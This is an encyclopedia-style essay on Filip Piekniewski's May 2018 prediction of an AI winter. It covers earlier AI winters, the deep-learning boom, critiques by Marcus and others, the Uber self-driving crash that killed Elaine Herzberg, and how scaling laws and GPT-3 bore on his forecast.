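# Filip Piekniewski's 2018 prediction of an AI winter and the deep-learning optimists

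## Deep learning's boom and the first talk of a new winter, 2012 to early 2018

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply after disappointing results. On 28 May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, published a blog post called "AI winter is well on its way". He thought deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's advances in AI, had stopped improving as its models grew. He expected self-driving cars to expose the problem and investment to then collapse. People now often cite the post as a failed prediction. It came six years into a boom, after well-known researchers had already argued in public over whether the boom would last.

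### The earlier winters, and what the word means

Histories of AI usually count two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) recounts that before the first, researchers had built programs that reasoned by logic, an approach that did not scale to the richness of real problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and many accounts blame him for the collapse of British funding. That year the US Congress also barred ARPA, the defence agency that had paid for much of the early work, from funding research without a direct military use.

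The second winter ended a boom in expert systems, programs that stored a human specialist's knowledge as hundreds of hand-written rules. Investment in them had reached about $1 billion a year by 1985, according to estimates Senator cites. The programs then proved unreliable outside their narrow subjects and expensive to maintain. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, the computer maker DEC, which ran the most publicised system, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, and few other companies could afford that.

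Haigh also traces the name "AI Winter" to 1984, when money was pouring into the field. That year the Yale professor Drew McDermott asked a conference audience to imagine that within five years the US military's big AI programme "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", every startup fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, but he thought it unlikely. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the military's research agency, gave up its attempt to build a self-driving land vehicle, and most of the rest of McDermott's scenario followed. The idea that the failure of self-driving vehicles could harm the whole field is therefore much older than deep learning. The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, since the market for expert systems failed mainly because customers could not find or pay the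 staff to run them.

Haigh doubts that the first AI winter happened. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he points to the membership of SIGART, then the main American association for people interested in AI. It grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, during the supposed winter. He argues that any cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose people were the most likely to write the memoirs.

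Whether he is right depends on what "winter" means. In a discussion that AIhub published in March 2020, Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt pointed out that people use the word for a cooling of overheated expectations, a drop in funding, or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University answered that it usually means the drop in funding. These need not happen together, since expectations can cool while investors keep paying, and a laboratory can lose its grant while its research is going well.

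Funding is the easiest of these to check, once someone sets a threshold. In 2023, one forecaster chose a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI, but admitted that this was generous to the pessimists, because investment could halve without causing anything much like a winter. The test is therefore more reliable for ruling out a winter than for confirming one.

### What deep learning is, and why it drew so much money

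Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is in effect one long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple units, and produces a score for each possible answer, like "cat" or "lorry". Each connection between units multiplies the value it carries by an adjustable number called a parameter. The number of parameters is a common measure of a network's size.

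Training sets the parameters. The network receives a labelled photograph, and the training program measures the error, which is how far the network's scores are from the right answer. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, a parameter *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats these steps millions of times, one photograph after another, and the network learns to recognise a cat without anyone writing down what one looks like.

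Training a network takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers call compute. The compute needed grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so a network ten times larger that trains on ten times as much data needs about a hundred times the compute. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, data and compute.

The idea of training layered networks was decades old when it led to a breakthrough in 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual contest on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that was the standard test for programs that classify images. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories, according to Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018). Marcus attributes the breakthrough partly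 to growth in computing power and data, which had made the old technique practical for the first time.

Companies cared because little in the method was specific to photographs. A network learns to map inputs to outputs, so it can also map speech sounds to words, or the pixels of a video game to joystick positions. Deep learning was on the front page of the *New York Times* before the end of the year. Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu started bidding against one another for the few people who knew how to do it. Four years later, in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, Lewis-Kraus reported seven-figure starting salaries and university departments thinned out by the hiring.

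Then in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with far too many possible positions for any computer to search them all. Mind Matters (2020) lists the match among the milestones that AI passed many years earlier than people had expected. The match was the boom's most famous demonstration, but it probably did less than AlexNet to cause the spending, because the hiring race that Lewis-Kraus described had begun more than three years earlier.

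### Andrew Ng's case that no winter was coming

Andrew Ng was among the boom's most prominent advocates. He had founded the Google Brain team and moved to Baidu as chief scientist in 2014 (*Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, 2016). In December 2016, while he was still at Baidu, *MIT Technology Review* ran an article presenting his argument under the headline "AI winter isn't coming". Ng relied on chip makers' roadmaps, which promised more computing power for several years to come. By this reasoning, if deep learning depends on computing power and that power keeps growing, the progress that attracts money has no obvious reason to stop. The article appeared about a year and a half before Piekniewski's post.

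Sutskever, by then research director at OpenAI, made a similar argument at a panel in San Francisco in June 2017. According to Fortune China (2017), he called computing power the "oxygen" of deep learning and said further breakthroughs would depend first of all on better hardware, of which he expected no shortage.

Roadmaps are good evidence about chips but not about what neural networks will do with them, and the argument needs both. A similar assumption had already failed once in AI. When the US military launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, its planners assumed that existing methods for vision and language would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. Unlike those planners, Ng and Sutskever could point to a case where more hardware had worked. The neural networks of the 1980s were "ridiculously small" and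 starved of data, as Hanson put it in the AIhub discussion, and AlexNet was to a large extent the same idea made bigger. In 2017, nobody knew whether increasing the scale again, to sizes not yet tried, would also work.

### The doubts already in print

On the same panel as Sutskever, Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained of "way too much hype" (Vanian, 2017, *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence*). In December, François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the widely used neural-network software Keras, wrote that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech during 2016 and 2017.

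The most quotable doubt came from Hinton himself, who told Steve LeVine of Axios at a Toronto conference in September 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the method he had helped to introduce in a 1986 paper. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, according to the excerpt from LeVine's report in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*. Other scientists at the conference told LeVine that back-propagation still had a central part to play. The remark carried a lot of weight with sceptics because Hinton was one of the three people behind AlexNet, and arguably more than it deserved. He was talking about how to reach AI in the long run, not forecasting that progress or funding would stall. Developers kept using back-propagation, and by 2023 Hinton was alarmed by how fast AI had progressed since 2018. "Look at how it was five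 years ago and how it is now," he said then, as quoted in Fortune (2024).

Gary Marcus published the fullest critique in January 2018. He was a psychologist at New York University and had founded an AI startup that Uber later bought. He listed ten objections to deep learning, of which three matter most here.

One is the amount of data it needs. Marcus invents the word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who hears that definition once can immediately say whether they have any. Deep-learning systems in 2018 could not learn from a definition and needed thousands or millions of examples instead. Hinton shared some of this worry and had warned in a 2017 paper that standard image networks might need exponentially more labelled data to recognise objects from new angles.

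Marcus also thought the networks' learning was shallower than it looked. DeepMind's systems had become superb at Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball and paddle, and admirers said one had realised that it should tunnel through the wall. But a later, more efficient DeepMind system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly up the screen or put a new wall in the middle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found something similar in language. They tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a paragraph of text, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when they added an irrelevant sentence to each paragraph.

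Marcus thought both complaints stemmed from a single fault, which was that networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples and badly on cases outside them. He illustrated this with his own experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to repeat numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. The networks could then repeat some even numbers that were not in the training set, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14, for instance, as the answer to 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1 during training. Adding more units or layers did not help.

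Marcus and Ng's real disagreement is over that last detail. If the fault lies in how networks generalise, the faster chips that manufacturers plan to build will not fix it. But the evidence for so strong a conclusion was thin. The 1997 networks had three layers and were tiny even by the standards of 2012. For modern networks Marcus relied on newer studies, such as one in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that language networks failed when a test required them to combine familiar pieces in systematically new ways. These studies show that the weakness had persisted through twenty years of growth, but they could not show that it would last another five. Marcus seems to have known this, since the headings of nine of his ten objections include the words "thus far".

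Marcus was also worried about funding. Ng had written in the *Harvard Business Review* that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Marcus replied that people understand sentences in under a second and machines could not, and that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as one image classifier had done with a 3D-printed turtle. He thought promises like Ng's set the field up for another winter, and that driverless cars were the most likely trigger. If they turned out to be unsafe at scale, or never became fully autonomous, all of AI could face "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". In 2016 *Business Insider* had forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, a prediction that Melanie Mitchell recalled in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Marcus's warning was almost the same as McDermott's from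 1984, and it came four months before Piekniewski's.

Marcus still wanted researchers to use deep learning, but as one tool among several. He considered some candidates for the other tools. One was to let networks learn from unlabeled video, an approach that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, was promoting. The network sees one frame and tries to predict the next, and the actual next frame serves as the correct answer in place of a label. Marcus thought this useful but did not expect it to fix the faults on his list.

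Piekniewski expected much more from it. He worked in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, and he held that an AI system should learn by predicting what it will perceive next. For example, to predict that a ball rolling behind a box will come out on the other side, and roughly when, a system has to learn something about how objects move and persist, whereas a classifier needs only whatever visual cues distinguish a ball from a box. This view gave him reason to regard the ImageNet contest as a poor guide to intelligence, however high the scores went. Like Marcus with his startup, he also had a stake in the claim that the dominant method was reaching its limits.

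## The post of May 2018, the objections and his replies

In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to date. He thought the signs of a "huge decline" in deep learning, and probably in AI as a whole, were already visible to anyone who looked past the publicity. He was "fairly positive" that the winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but he gave no year and said he had no idea how deep it would be or what would follow it.

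The forecast is therefore short and vague. Piekniewski spends most of the post arguing for it from the mood among researchers, the results of making networks bigger, and the state of self-driving cars.

### The mood among researchers

Piekniewski thought the field's leading figures had lost confidence, and he tried to measure this by counting Andrew Ng's tweets. Ng averaged 0.413 a day in 2013, 0.605 in 2014, 0.320 in 2015, 0.802 in 2016, 0.668 in 2017, and 0.263 in 2018 up to 24 May. The 2018 rate is the lowest, but it is not far below the rate for 2015, in the middle of the boom. Anyone using this method at the end of 2015 would have announced a winter a few months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Ng also tweeted more in 2017 than in 2013 or 2014. The count covers only one person, who may tweet less for reasons unrelated to his confidence in the field.

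His other signs were similar. DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned by playing against itself. Yann LeCun had stepped down as Facebook's head of AI research to become its chief AI scientist. Well-known researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, and Piekniewski thought they were seeking government grants. He inferred that Google and Facebook were losing interest, though he conceded that all this was "just the body language". He gave no figures for research budgets or hiring, which would have been direct evidence.

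### OpenAI's chart and the ceiling on ImageNet

The argument about scaling is more serious. Piekniewski asked whether a network with a thousand times AlexNet's 60 million parameters would be a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred. He answered with a chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which OpenAI had published twelve days before his post in its analysis *AI and compute* (2018). It plots the compute used to train well-known AI systems against their dates, measured in petaflop/s-days of about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each. Compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, and OpenAI took this as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018.

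Piekniewski thought the chart showed "the exact opposite". He argued that the image classifiers on it had stopped gaining much somewhere between ten and a hundred times AlexNet's compute. The highest points belonged to game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which use much of their compute to generate training data by simulating games, and nobody can simulate the real world that way.

The chart alone cannot settle this because it does not show performance. The table below puts the chart's compute estimates next to error rates on ImageNet. AlexNet's error rates come from *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), and the others come from *Xception* (Chollet, 2016), which introduced the last network in the table.

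| Network | Year | Right answer not among its five best guesses | First guess wrong | Training compute (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 9.9% | 28.5% | about 20 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 6.7% | 23.0% | about 20 |
| Xception | 2016 | 5.5% | 21.0% | about 90 |

OpenAI's estimate of the compute used to train Xception works out at about 860 times AlexNet's, but it assumes 60 graphics chips running for 30 days. Chollet trained on ImageNet for about three days with those 60 chips. The runs that lasted over a month used a private Google collection of 350 million photographs. The ImageNet result therefore took closer to a tenth of the compute OpenAI estimated.

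Piekniewski was partly right. As he said, much of the progress came from better designs rather than size. For example, ResNet made a third fewer errors than VGG with roughly the same compute. The gains were also getting smaller.

But the gains on a test like this have to get smaller, whatever the method. Suppose each year's best program removes a quarter of the previous one's errors. That is a gain of 5 percentage points when the error rate is 20%, but only 0.75 of a point when it is 3%. The gains shrink towards zero along with the error rate, even if the proportional improvement never changes.

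The end of the ImageNet contest looked much like this. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu, Shen, Albanie and colleagues (2017) reported that their winning entry cut the five-guess error from the previous year's 2.991% to 2.251%. (Their entry combined several networks, so these figures are not comparable with the table.) The drop was only three-quarters of a point, but it removed a quarter of the remaining errors. A graph of such scores flattens both when the method stops improving and when the test has few errors left to remove. Piekniewski himself called ImageNet "effectively solved", and a solved test can no longer show whether a bigger network is better. Networks were still improving on the stricter first-guess measure, which had more room left. One of Hu and colleagues' networks got that error down to 17.3% in 2017.

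Piekniewski also asked whether a network a thousand times larger than AlexNet would give "qualitatively better results" and answered "Apparently not". But none of the image classifiers in the table is close to that size. Xception has about 23 million parameters, well under half of AlexNet's total, and Piekniewski noticed that parameter counts had not kept pace with compute. His evidence therefore came from networks that did far more arithmetic than AlexNet but were not vastly larger. In the following years, researchers did build networks thousands of times larger, which they trained mostly on text, and the results contradicted his answer.

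He also thought that extra compute helps little without far more data, and that data on that scale exists in practice only in simulated games. The first claim was reasonable, but the second was already wrong in 2017, when *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* described training a network on 300 million real photographs, 250 times as many as in ImageNet. The chart's best example of scaling outside games was Google's translation system, which learned from real text using about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute. Piekniewski dismissed it because Google Translate "still sucks", though he allowed that it had arguably improved.

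OpenAI included the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the most important design of the period and the type of network behind later language models, in a list of results that had needed little compute. Training the transformer had taken about 15 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

Piekniewski offered better evidence in a follow-up post, the "Addendum", published on 6 June 2018. He cited a study in which researchers collected new photographs to match CIFAR-10, another standard image test, and found that existing classifiers did substantially worse on them. Other researchers had fooled classifiers by shifting or rotating a picture slightly, or by changing a single pixel. These results are good evidence that high scores exaggerated what the networks had learned. They did not show whether much larger networks would be equally brittle.

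### Nvidia, Tesla and the road

Piekniewski expected the weakness to show first in self-driving cars. The chip maker Nvidia had promoted an "end-to-end" approach, in which a single network turns camera images into driving commands. California required companies to report disengagements, the moments in testing when a self-driving system hands control to a human or the human takes it. Piekniewski concluded from the previous year's reports that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a disengagement.

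His explanation was that a camera image contains an enormous amount of information, while the correct answer is just a few numbers, such as a steering angle. With so little to correct it, a network can get the training examples right by picking up accidental patterns in the images. If it also had to predict the whole next scene, every part of the picture could be used to correct it. The argument is coherent and consistent with Nvidia's record, but that record covers only one company. Disengagement rates also depend heavily on which roads a company chooses and how readily its drivers take over, so they reveal little about the best cars of 2018.

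Tesla had promised a drive across the United States with no human help, but missed the date. In February 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company could have done it, but only with specialised code that would work for one route. He expected progress in neural networks to look slow for a long time and then suddenly become obvious. Piekniewski replied that he could see no such pattern, either in OpenAI's chart or in the distances that cars covered between disengagements. He added that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, still could not recognise a traffic light or get round a roundabout. Piekniewski was plainly right about the broken promise, and Musk's excuse comes close to conceding his complaint that the systems did not generalise.

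### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Piekniewski thought the death of Elaine Herzberg had done more than any other event to burst the bubble. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, released its first findings on 24 May, according to Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). Piekniewski published his post four days later.

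According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it calculated that the car needed to brake hard. To prevent erratic behaviour, Uber had set the car not to make emergency stops when the computer was driving, and it had not designed the system to alert the operator.

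Piekniewski acknowledged the "general system design failure" but was struck more by the seconds the software had spent working out what the object was. He argued that a human driver sees an obstacle, reacts by reflex, and only afterwards names it. Evolution had produced such reflexes over a very long time, and nobody was training machines to have them.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out a year and a half later and gives the sequence of events in much more detail.

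| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
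| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The predictions kept failing because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the classification. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but at each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber's engineers had also not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators regularly encountered people doing so.

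The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of impact. The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

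The operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Several months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators.

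Piekniewski was right about the classification, and it looks worse in the final report than he knew, because the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But poor perception led to a death because of choices by Uber's engineers and managers, which could be corrected without a new theory of vision. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result look better than it should, but when a British research centre re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

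Uber's later software also avoided the collision in a simulation, but Uber ran that test itself, on a crash it had already studied. The Volvo's standard braking is stronger evidence, because the car came from the factory with something close to the reflex Piekniewski wanted, and Uber had switched it off. The crash is therefore much better evidence about how Uber ran its tests than about the limits of deep learning.

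### The objections and the Addendum

Piekniewski (2018) wrote in *AI winter*, his update to the forecast, that by the end of October the post had drawn nearly a quarter of a million views and that Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC had picked it up. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) mentioned his criticism alongside Herzberg's death and the dates that carmakers had announced for self-driving cars (2018 for Tesla, 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford).

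Some readers partly agreed with the post. In a thread on the forum Tildes, also titled *AI winter is well on its way*, one commenter accepted that the public had been led to expect too much of the next five years, but thought deep learning was nowhere near its limits. Another pointed out that the enormous compute bills were for training, and that many finished networks were cheap to run. A commenter who worked in the field and remembered the end of the previous winter found both camps too extreme. This commenter wrote that people had kept using the older techniques through that winter and only the media hype had disappeared. The commenter expected the hype around deep learning to fade too, while unglamorous uses spread through manufacturing and agriculture, but did not predict a collapse in funding.

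Piekniewski answered his critics in the Addendum. The main objection was that AI, unlike in earlier booms, was already making money. Piekniewski granted that it had uses in image search, speech recognition and perhaps surveillance. But he argued that investors had paid for future returns, and that there would be a winter if actual returns fell short of what they expected, however useful the products were. This is a sound account of how booms end. The expert systems of the 1980s also had paying customers. But he also said that the "focal point" of the investment was self-driving vehicles, and he gave no figures for that. If most of the money was going elsewhere, the cars could disappoint without bringing down the rest of AI.

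Other readers complained that he had left out Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, which was testing cars with nobody at the wheel and planned to buy up to 60,000 vans. Piekniewski replied that Waymo ran those tests in a quiet part of Phoenix, at no more than 25 mph, where the phone signal was good enough for staff to monitor the cars constantly and remotely. He wrote that even if Waymo deployed a million such cars, it would prove nothing, because the company would be doing so "at a massive loss".

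It is fair to ask what remote staff would cost a taxi business, but he conflated monitoring a car with driving it. He also expected Google to keep paying for perhaps another ten years, unless one of its cars killed somebody. That weakens his forecast, because a sponsor that can absorb losses for a decade has no need to panic.

Some people took Piekniewski to mean that the hype was fading. He replied that it was "doing very well" and argued that hype is a "lagging indicator". In a market crash, he said, shareholders keep praising their shares while they look for buyers, and stop only once the buyers have gone. He expected the AI winter to become official long after first-stage funding for startups had dried up.

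This answer undermines his own first argument. If hype is the last thing to fall, a drop in Ng's tweets should not have been an early warning. It also makes the forecast much harder to refute. Continued enthusiasm can't count against it, because he expects enthusiasm right up to the crash, and neither can any single good year, because he set no date. When someone reposted the article to Hacker News in 2025, one commenter complained that such forecasters keep "adjusting the timeline when the previous prediction fails to materialize", according to a copy of the thread on the site frontpage, though Piekniewski had never given a timeline to adjust.

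He did make one prediction that anyone can check, which is that money for new startups should dry up first, while there is still plenty of publicity.

Piekniewski wrote that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists (investors who fund startups) likely to put money into AI, and that each AI startup that quietly closed would do the same. Taken literally, ten such events would leave about one investor in a thousand. Startups close so often that the money would have been gone almost at once, so he can hardly have meant this as a calculation. His looser claim, that deaths and failures on the road would drive investors out of AI in general, can be tested against funding figures.

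## Scaling and investment after the prediction, 2018 to 2026

For nearly two years after the post, many people in the field shared some of Piekniewski's doubts. In 2018 Chollet tweeted that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, yet progress was "the slowest in 5 years". Piekniewski quoted this in his October update as a sign that opinion was turning, though he thought the bubble would take a while to deflate.

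Around Halloween 2019 The Batch, Ng's newsletter, ran an item called *AI Winter Sets In*, which described how a winter might start, with big AI companies reporting poor earnings, press coverage turning hostile, and people treating the faults of self-driving cars as evidence against the whole field. The newsletter's writers saw "little sign of impending winter". Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before, and research depended less than ever on government money. The funding figure, which came from PricewaterhouseCoopers and the data firm CB Insights, was better evidence than a count of tweets, though Ng had an obvious interest in the newsletter's conclusion.

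The BBC's *Researchers*, published in January 2020, was gloomier. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, acknowledged that larger scale had brought impressive advances but thought harder problems would require learning from less data. DeepMind's head of research disagreed and said the field was "only just scratching the surface". Later that month, researchers at OpenAI published important measurements of how larger scale affects a language model.

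### Piekniewski's updates

By mid-2019 Piekniewski was treating almost every setback as confirmation of his prediction. In *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, Piekniewski (2019) wrote that "the AI bubble is bursting". He pointed to the closure of two robot makers, Jibo and Anki, and to reports that Ontario was cutting its spending on AI research, which he called "the first serious frostbite of the incoming winter". He also mocked OpenAI, which had just begun to seek profits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an audience that he had no idea how the company would earn revenue, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. A few months later Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion.

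OpenAI had also announced GPT-2, a language model (a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text). It had 1.5 billion parameters, 25 times as many as AlexNet. In May Piekniewski doubted that anyone could use it "for anything beyond amusement", and in November, in *AI update, late 2019*, he called it a "gibberish manufacturing machine" that understood nothing it wrote. GPT-2's text did often lose coherence, but he did not ask whether this happened less often than with smaller models, which was the question relevant to his forecast.

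He returned instead to ImageNet, writing that the compute available to AI had grown about 10,000-fold since 2015 while accuracy there "had barely moved". But the 10,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating OpenAI's trend for the largest training runs of any kind, and the largest of those had trained game-playing programs. He did not indicate that anyone had trained an image classifier with 10,000 times the compute and seen no improvement.

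Piekniewski was equally pessimistic about funding. In spring 2020 he expected the pandemic's economic damage to have a huge effect on AI. That December, he wrote in *AI Update, Late 2020* (Piekniewski, 2020) that funding felt "like it's a far cry" from the peak a few years earlier, and he expected public money to replace private. In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, he described the pandemic as deflating the hype.

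### Why larger language models kept improving

Piekniewski had argued in 2018 that more compute is of little use without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply it. Web text provided another source. To train a language model, a program takes a passage from a web page, hides what comes next, and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The page contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used 20 million web documents, or about 23 billion tokens. By comparison, the ImageNet contest had offered about a million photographs, and a person had to label each one.

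Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss of each one. The loss is a measure of error. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the researchers averaged this over the test text. They found that when the model and its data grow together in the right proportions, the loss *L* falls with training compute *C* as a power law:

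*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

Multiplying the compute by 1,000 therefore multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.050), which is about 0.71, a cut of 29%. If the loss starts at 3, the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 5%. With 1,000 times the compute, the loss falls to about 2.1 and the probability rises to about 12%.

A pessimist could fairly call this diminishing returns. Cutting the loss by another 29% takes another 1,000-fold increase in compute, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that with such a small exponent, enormous increases in compute produce modest reductions in loss. But the returns diminished at a steady, predictable rate, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the largest sizes they tried, although they knew it must flatten eventually. The model's shape hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide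 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. For the first time, a laboratory could estimate a much larger model's loss fairly well before paying to train it.

The curve did not show what the lower loss would be useful for. OpenAI found out by building GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 and about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. Piekniewski had asked about such a thousandfold increase in size in 2018 and doubted that it would bring "qualitatively better results".

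Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, compared GPT-3 with seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Researchers usually taught a language model a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a short instruction in the model's input, sometimes with 10 to 100 worked examples, and did not change its parameters. They called this few-shot learning when they supplied several examples and zero-shot when they supplied none.

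On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score matched or beat the best results from systems that were trained specifically for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models scored higher, and scores rose faster with size when the input contained examples. The larger models therefore knew more and were also better at learning a task from examples in the input. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's survey of the field, this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2.

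GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing a single definition of it. Two years earlier, Marcus had invented the word "schmister" to illustrate something deep learning could not do. His other complaints held up better. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also worried that some test questions had leaked into its training text. Even so, GPT-3 was clearly a different kind of tool from the systems in OpenAI's 2018 chart.

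Kaplan and colleagues turned out to be wrong about how to use additional compute. They had advised putting most of it into larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean a model about 5.4 times larger and less than twice as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that was trained with about as much compute. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the corrected law is still a power law and differs only in its coefficients. The correction was good news for the optimists because it meant laboratories could have been getting more for their money.

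Piekniewski made a better argument in a thread that New Savanna's *some statistical problems with ai* (2022) reproduces. He distinguished two kinds of random quantity. As you measure more people's heights, the average soon settles down. For some "fat-tailed" quantities it never does, because there is always a chance of a value extreme enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. He suspected that the rare situations a self-driving car meets are like this. If so, the next one will look like none of the earlier ones, and collecting more examples is futile. He thought people cope because they work out the mechanisms that produce events.

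This is a serious objection to relying on data alone, though he assumed the fat tails without measuring them. He added that "self-supervised" networks, which learn without labels by predicting what comes next, were "probably the right direction". Language models learn this way. Piekniewski had favoured predictive learning since before 2018, but for video and the physical world, and he dismissed it when it first worked at scale on text.

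### The argument from cost

Even if scaling worked, it might become unaffordable. In 2019 Piekniewski noted that the energy efficiency of chips was improving more slowly than before, so a model that took millions of dollars' worth of electricity to train would keep costing about that much. He expected electricity costs to end the boom soon.

Between about 2018 and 2021, others made a more precise version of this argument. If compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's chart, a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. Nobody could pay that, so the trend had to break, and a winter would follow unless somebody built human-level general intelligence first.

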